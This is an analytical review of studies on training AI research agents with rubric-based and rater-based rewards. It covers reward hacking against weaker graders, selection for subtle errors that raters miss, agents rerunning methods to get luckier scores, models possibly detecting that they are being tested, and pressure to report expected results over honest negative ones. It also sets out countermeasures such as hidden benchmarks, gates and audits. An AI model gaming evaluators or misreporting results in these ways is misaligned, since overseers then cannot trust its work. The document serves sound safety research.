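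The loss in value depends on how the parts combine. If a paper's true value is √x + √y, moving from an even split between x and y to a 90/10 split lowers it by 11%. If the value is √x × √y, because a flawless study of a pointless question is worth little, the same change lowers it by 40%.

### Training keeps the errors that raters miss

Training on ratings also changes which errors appear in the work. Bowkis and colleagues call this optimisation pressure. Suppose, for example, that 60% of a model's papers are sound, 20% contain an obvious error and 20% contain a subtle one. Raters pass every sound paper, but reject 90% of papers with an obvious error and 10% of those with a subtle one. Of the papers that pass, 75% are sound, 2.5% contain an obvious error and 22.5% contain a subtle one. If the model learns to write papers like these, its error rate falls from 40% to 25%, but nine in ten of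 the remaining errors are subtle ones, which raters usually miss.

The outcome is worse if the subtle error makes a result look more impressive. Suppose sound papers pass 75% of the time, because correct results are often modest, while papers with a subtle error pass 95% of the time. At first, one paper in five contains such an error. After ten rounds in which the model imitates the papers that passed, 73% of its papers contain one. Over the same rounds the pass rate rises from 79% to 90%, so the model appears to the developer to be improving steadily.

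Bowkis and colleagues expect some of these errors to be very hard to find. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so a model could also detect that it is being tested from clues that a human reviewer would never check. They also worry about agents that invent their own measures of alignment, since a flaw in such a measure would affect every study that optimises against it.

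A model can probably exploit a fixed list of checks by junior raters more easily than it can exploit a senior rater's judgment. If the same 20 items apply to every paper, the model gets thousands of consistent signals about how to satisfy them and isn't penalized for neglecting anything else. A senior rater who reads freely may examine the data in one paper and the baselines in the next, and can object to a trick that nobody anticipated.

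Free reading has weaknesses too. Seniors may prefer confident writing, familiar theories or results they were hoping for, and a model could learn to provide them. Developers also can't afford a senior rating for every output, so they would probably fit a reward model to a limited number of ratings. The model being trained can then learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes as well as the seniors'. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on repairing faulty rubrics, cites earlier work in which optimising a learned reward model too far lowered the score from a second, "gold" reward model.

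*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes mistakes in applying a rubric from gaps in the rubric. In one experiment, a model was trained on medical questions with a strong AI grader. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. According to the paper, a model can satisfy more of the listed criteria while its answers become less precise, relevant or concise. The experiment shows that applying a rubric accurately is not enough if the rubric is incomplete, but it doesn't show which answers doctors would prefer, because all the judges were AI models.

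### Research plans graded with rubrics from papers

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to plan research using rubrics that came from published papers. The machine-learning version worked like this:

1. Llama 4 Maverick read an accepted conference paper and wrote up to three research goals, each with 15 rubric items and a reference solution.
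2. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list to ten items and kept the best goal from each paper, which left 6,872 goals for training.
3. Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, wrote eight plans for a goal without seeing the rubric.
4. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans, with the rubric and the reference solution in front of it. An item counted as satisfied only if that part of the plan also met seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient.
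5. The reward was the share of items satisfied, with a penalty for plans over 750 words. Training made the better-scoring plans in each group of eight more likely.

No human rated any plans until training was over. Then 25 experts, from graduate students to senior practitioners, compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the untrained model's. They also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

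The experts' preferences on separate criteria were less uniform:

| Criterion | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Addresses the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better outcomes | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clear to execute | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

Cost efficiency was one of the seven guidelines, so the poor result on feasibility isn't simply due to a gap in the rubric. The grader judged cost efficiency badly, and including a quality in a rubric doesn't protect it if the rater can't recognise it. As training went on, the grader rated the plans as more cost-efficient, while Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, rated them as less so.

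The overall scores also diverged after about 120 steps, when Claude Sonnet 4's scores stopped improving while the grader's kept rising through the end of training. Later plans contained unnecessary details that may have led the weaker grader to score them too highly. The team therefore used the version from step 100.

AI judges also varied in how well they matched the experts. GPT-5-Thinking did best, agreeing with the majority of experts about which plan was better in 75.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed in 73.9% of cases (kappa 0.27), and Claude Sonnet 4 in 50% (kappa 0.08). The team had used Claude Sonnet 4 to decide when to stop training. For that purpose it marked rubric items instead of choosing between plans, but its marks didn't match the experts' well either, so experts might have chosen a different stopping point.

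The experts' overall preference is good evidence that the training improved more than just the rubric score, at least for machine learning. The team had no human ratings for medical research. When AI judges compared whole medical plans, GPT-5-Thinking chose the trained model's plan 61% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 69% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4 chose it only 29% of the time.

Goel and colleagues deliberately left judgments of novelty and scientific value to the people who set the goals, so the study doesn't show whether training on a rubric improves research taste. Nobody carried out the plans either, so the preferred plans might not succeed in practice. In an earlier experiment by Si and colleagues, AI-generated ideas lost their lead once researchers had tested them.

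### An agent trained to replicate figures

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) used a rubric to reward finished experiments. For each task, they removed a results figure from a paper and gave an agent an hour and part of one GPU to reproduce the figure, scaling the experiment down if necessary. The 310 tasks came from 100 well-known papers. The 242 training tasks came from machine-learning papers, and the 68 test tasks came from papers that apply AI to other sciences.

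Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric would focus more on the paper's claim than on details such as axis ranges. PaperBench's hand-written trees, by contrast, took weeks each. The rubrics covered resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness to its method, use of the available computing, and scientific integrity. GPT-5.5 then had ten minutes to inspect the agent's files and could rerun code. During the final stages of training, the reward was the average of three such assessments.

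The agent, called Faraday, is a small model that directs a much larger coding agent. After training, it scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks. Its average score on the test tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Automatically improving GPT-5.5's prompt barely narrowed the gap.

All these scores come from the same kind of judge that provided the reward, so the human study matters more. Twenty people with a PhD or working towards one ranked replications from best to worst by their own judgment, producing 117 rankings. The team used Kendall's tau for one comparison. Tau is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If there are no ties, (1 + tau) / 2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order.

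| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order, if no ties |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | 60% |
| Judge without a task-specific rubric and a person | 0.15 | 58% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and itself, on a second run | 0.66 | 83% |

The rubric made the judge much more consistent but brought it only slightly closer to people's opinions. However, the team chose the ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, so agreement with people would probably be higher on ordinary tasks.

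People also ranked 41 of Faraday's replications that the rubric judge had scored well above rivals' work. In 29 cases, they preferred Faraday's work to both Claude's and GPT-5.5's. So the judge's strongest preferences usually matched people's, but Falck and colleagues point out that this doesn't show whether people would prefer Faraday's work on average.

The team also examined by hand the tasks where Faraday had its largest leads. In one, Faraday built the self-improvement process that a figure was meant to test, while the rival agent just wrote in an improvement that the process might have discovered. This suggests that the reward taught Faraday something about doing experiments properly. But four researchers who each reviewed a replication of their own paper found faults as well as strengths. One thought the chosen problem was "probably too easy", and another complained of needlessly convoluted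 code. On the training tasks, Faraday only matched Claude on integrity and faithfulness to the method, though it led in the other three areas.

Falck and colleagues suggest that judging a whole project afterwards may discourage reward hacking, because the judge is a moving target. That is plausible for a judge that can open and rerun the code. But each task had only one rubric. With ten tasks per step for 659 steps, the model saw each task about 27 times and made eight attempts each time. A model could learn a lot about how a judge scores from that many attempts.

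Using well-regarded papers also hid a problem. If a published result is wrong, an honest agent will fail to reproduce it, and a rubric that rewards support for the paper's claim will give the agent a lower score. Training could then teach it to produce the expected figure regardless of what it found. This matters in alignment research, where an honest negative result about a safety technique may be the most useful thing an agent can report. Falck and colleagues acknowledge that using a wider range of papers would require judges that recognise when a result doesn't replicate.

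### Searching for alignment methods with benchmarks

Chen and colleagues studied a case where most of the evaluation could rely on checkable measures. Their automated alignment researchers, agents running Claude Opus 4.8, looked for ways to reduce ten known failures in small open models. Nobody trained the agents themselves on the scores, but trying hundreds of methods and building on the best ones selects for high scores, much as training would.

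For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed methods, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes per method. Three to five benchmarks then measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores across the benchmarks, which falls to zero if any one benchmark shows no improvement. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0. Using a geometric mean also limits the shift of effort described above. If the reward multiplies √x and √y, using the weights 3/4 and 1/4 as exponents, the checkable part takes 75% of the effort instead of 90%.

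The team hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents and left it out of the score they could see. For all ten failures, the method that did best on the visible benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the hidden one. The methods selected for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They also did better on almost all the tests run with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour from another. But when agents optimised only a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

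For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety had up to eight hours to develop methods, and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, though they had the advantage of being able to revise their methods.

The hidden benchmarks make it unlikely that the agents had only found tricks for particular test questions, but they can't rule out a weakness that all the tests share. Some hidden tests closely resembled the visible ones. The one for power seeking, for example, used other games from one of the visible benchmarks. Petri provided fresh situations, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the conversations, and it looked for failures the team had already defined. The study also didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training, or whether the methods damaged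 abilities that nobody measured.

People made the important judgments before the search began, when they chose what to measure and inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each candidate benchmark. This is an efficient use of a senior person's time, because one set of benchmarks can be used to evaluate about 150 methods.

A smaller experiment added a judgment component. For two failures, an agent could proceed with a method only if an AI judge considered it novel enough. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the Petri tests, the more novel method did much better for power seeking but worse for sycophancy. This is weak evidence because there was only one extra agent run for each failure, but it suggests that raising a novelty score doesn't reliably produce better research.

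### Hidden and changing items

Goel, Falck and their co-authors hid the rubrics from the model they were training. This stops a model from copying the criteria into its answer, but the model can still learn from the rewards which kinds of answer score well. A hidden test whose results never affect training, like the one Chen and colleagues used, reveals much less. It loses some of its value if developers repeatedly use it to choose between models.

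Another option is to vary the items during training. According to *RubricArmor*, the method in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of the criteria at every training step. In a split evaluation, this could save junior raters a lot of time, since they might check only five of 20 items on each paper. But if all the items have equal weight, a model's average score over many random selections is the same as its score on the full list. Random selection makes it harder for the model to adapt to one particular set of items, but the model still loses no points for a flaw that none of the 20 items covers.

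Adding new items addresses that problem more directly. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises its criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training starts. In a split evaluation, seniors could try to write bad papers that pass the junior checks, both before and during training, then add items that catch them. Each repair still depends on a person or model noticing the fault.

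### Gates before a senior score

Gates can counter the shift of effort towards checks. Suppose a paper must reach x = 0.5 to pass, and after that only the senior's score, which depends on √y, counts. The best strategy is then an even split, because further effort on the checks adds nothing to the score.

But an AI system under pressure may also do no better than the gate requires. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general abilities, but their tests were too small to detect drops of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. For all ten failures, the winning methods reduced the models' ability to follow instructions, and for five the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The gate prevented a collapse but allowed losses that a developer might care about.

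Repeated attempts weaken gates further. If a gate wrongly passes a faulty paper 5% of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance that the paper passes at least once in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.994

Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their 1,601 methods, and 26 of those cases involved rerunning the same method in the hope of a luckier score. One rerun reached the top three for its failure, but none of the cheating attempts became a method the team reported. Making the first verdict on a piece of work final would remove much of the incentive to rerun it.

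A very strict gate has the opposite problem. In Lee and colleagues' benchmark, none of 135 submissions passed all three gates. If every submission had received a reward of zero, a model in training would have had nothing to learn from. Developers could start with partial credit and tighten the gates as the model improves.

### Senior ratings on a random sample

Seniors could rate a random sample of papers, and the developer could use the difference between their scores and the juniors' to correct the reward. If J is the junior score, S the senior score and p the chance that a senior reads the paper, the reward would be

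- J, if no senior reads it
- J + (S − J) / p, if a senior does

On average, this score equals the one a senior would give, even though seniors read few papers. The model must not be able to tell which papers the seniors will read.

The drawback is that the correction is noisy. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, seniors read 5% of papers, and junior scores are 0.2 too high. One paper in 20 then loses 4 points and the rest get no correction, so the correction has a standard deviation of 0.87, nearly as large as the whole scale. Averaged over 1,000 papers, the noise falls to about 0.03, so 50 senior readings are enough to show that junior scores have drifted. But the noise makes the corrected score a poor reward for any single paper, and the 50 readings would take 300 senior hours at six hours each.

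None of these studies tried such a correction with senior researchers. The closest evidence is Goel and colleagues' use of a stronger model to decide when to stop training. *Rubric Dropout* uses a similar warning system, in which the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family grade the same answers every 20 training steps. The researchers track how many criteria the training judge passes but the stronger judge rejects. Senior researchers could replace the stronger judge, and the developer could stop training when the junior score rises but the senior score doesn't. This would miss flaws that both juniors and seniors overlook.

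### Penalties for errors found later

Some errors are discovered only when other researchers build on the work. A developer could penalise these errors afterwards. If an error raises the reward by g and is later discovered with probability q, the penalty has to exceed g / q for the error to lower the expected reward. An error that adds 0.2 to the score and has a 10% chance of discovery would need a penalty of more than 2, twice the maximum score.

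Such a large penalty would also apply to honest work that turned out to be wrong, and could teach a model to make only safe, uninteresting claims. It might be fairer to reserve the largest penalties for concealment, such as leaving failed experiments out of a paper, and to penalise honest mistakes lightly. But penalising concealment could also reward models that hide things better.

The developer may also have replaced the model by the time anyone finds the error, though it could still use the case to train the next model or add a check to the rubric. In alignment research, the discovery may come too late to prevent harm. None of the training experiments described here tested delayed penalties.

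### Work that is easier to check

A developer can also reward a model for making its work easier to check, or require it to, as Chen and colleagues did. Before training a target model, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden data and other shortcuts, and another rejected the code if it differed materially from the paper. The study didn't compare runs with and without these rules, so their effect is unknown.

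Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking agents to point out the important decisions in their work. They also propose having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. The score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from the condensed version. Reviewers would have far less to read, but a condensed version that repeated the original mistakes could still score well.

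Measuring whether raters find errors would be better than rewarding work that merely seems clear, which is risky because fluent writing can hide a weak argument. Bowkis and colleagues propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to catch them. Developers could hide the same errors in ordinary papers and in papers written to be easy to check, give both to junior raters, and reward the format in which the raters find more errors per hour.
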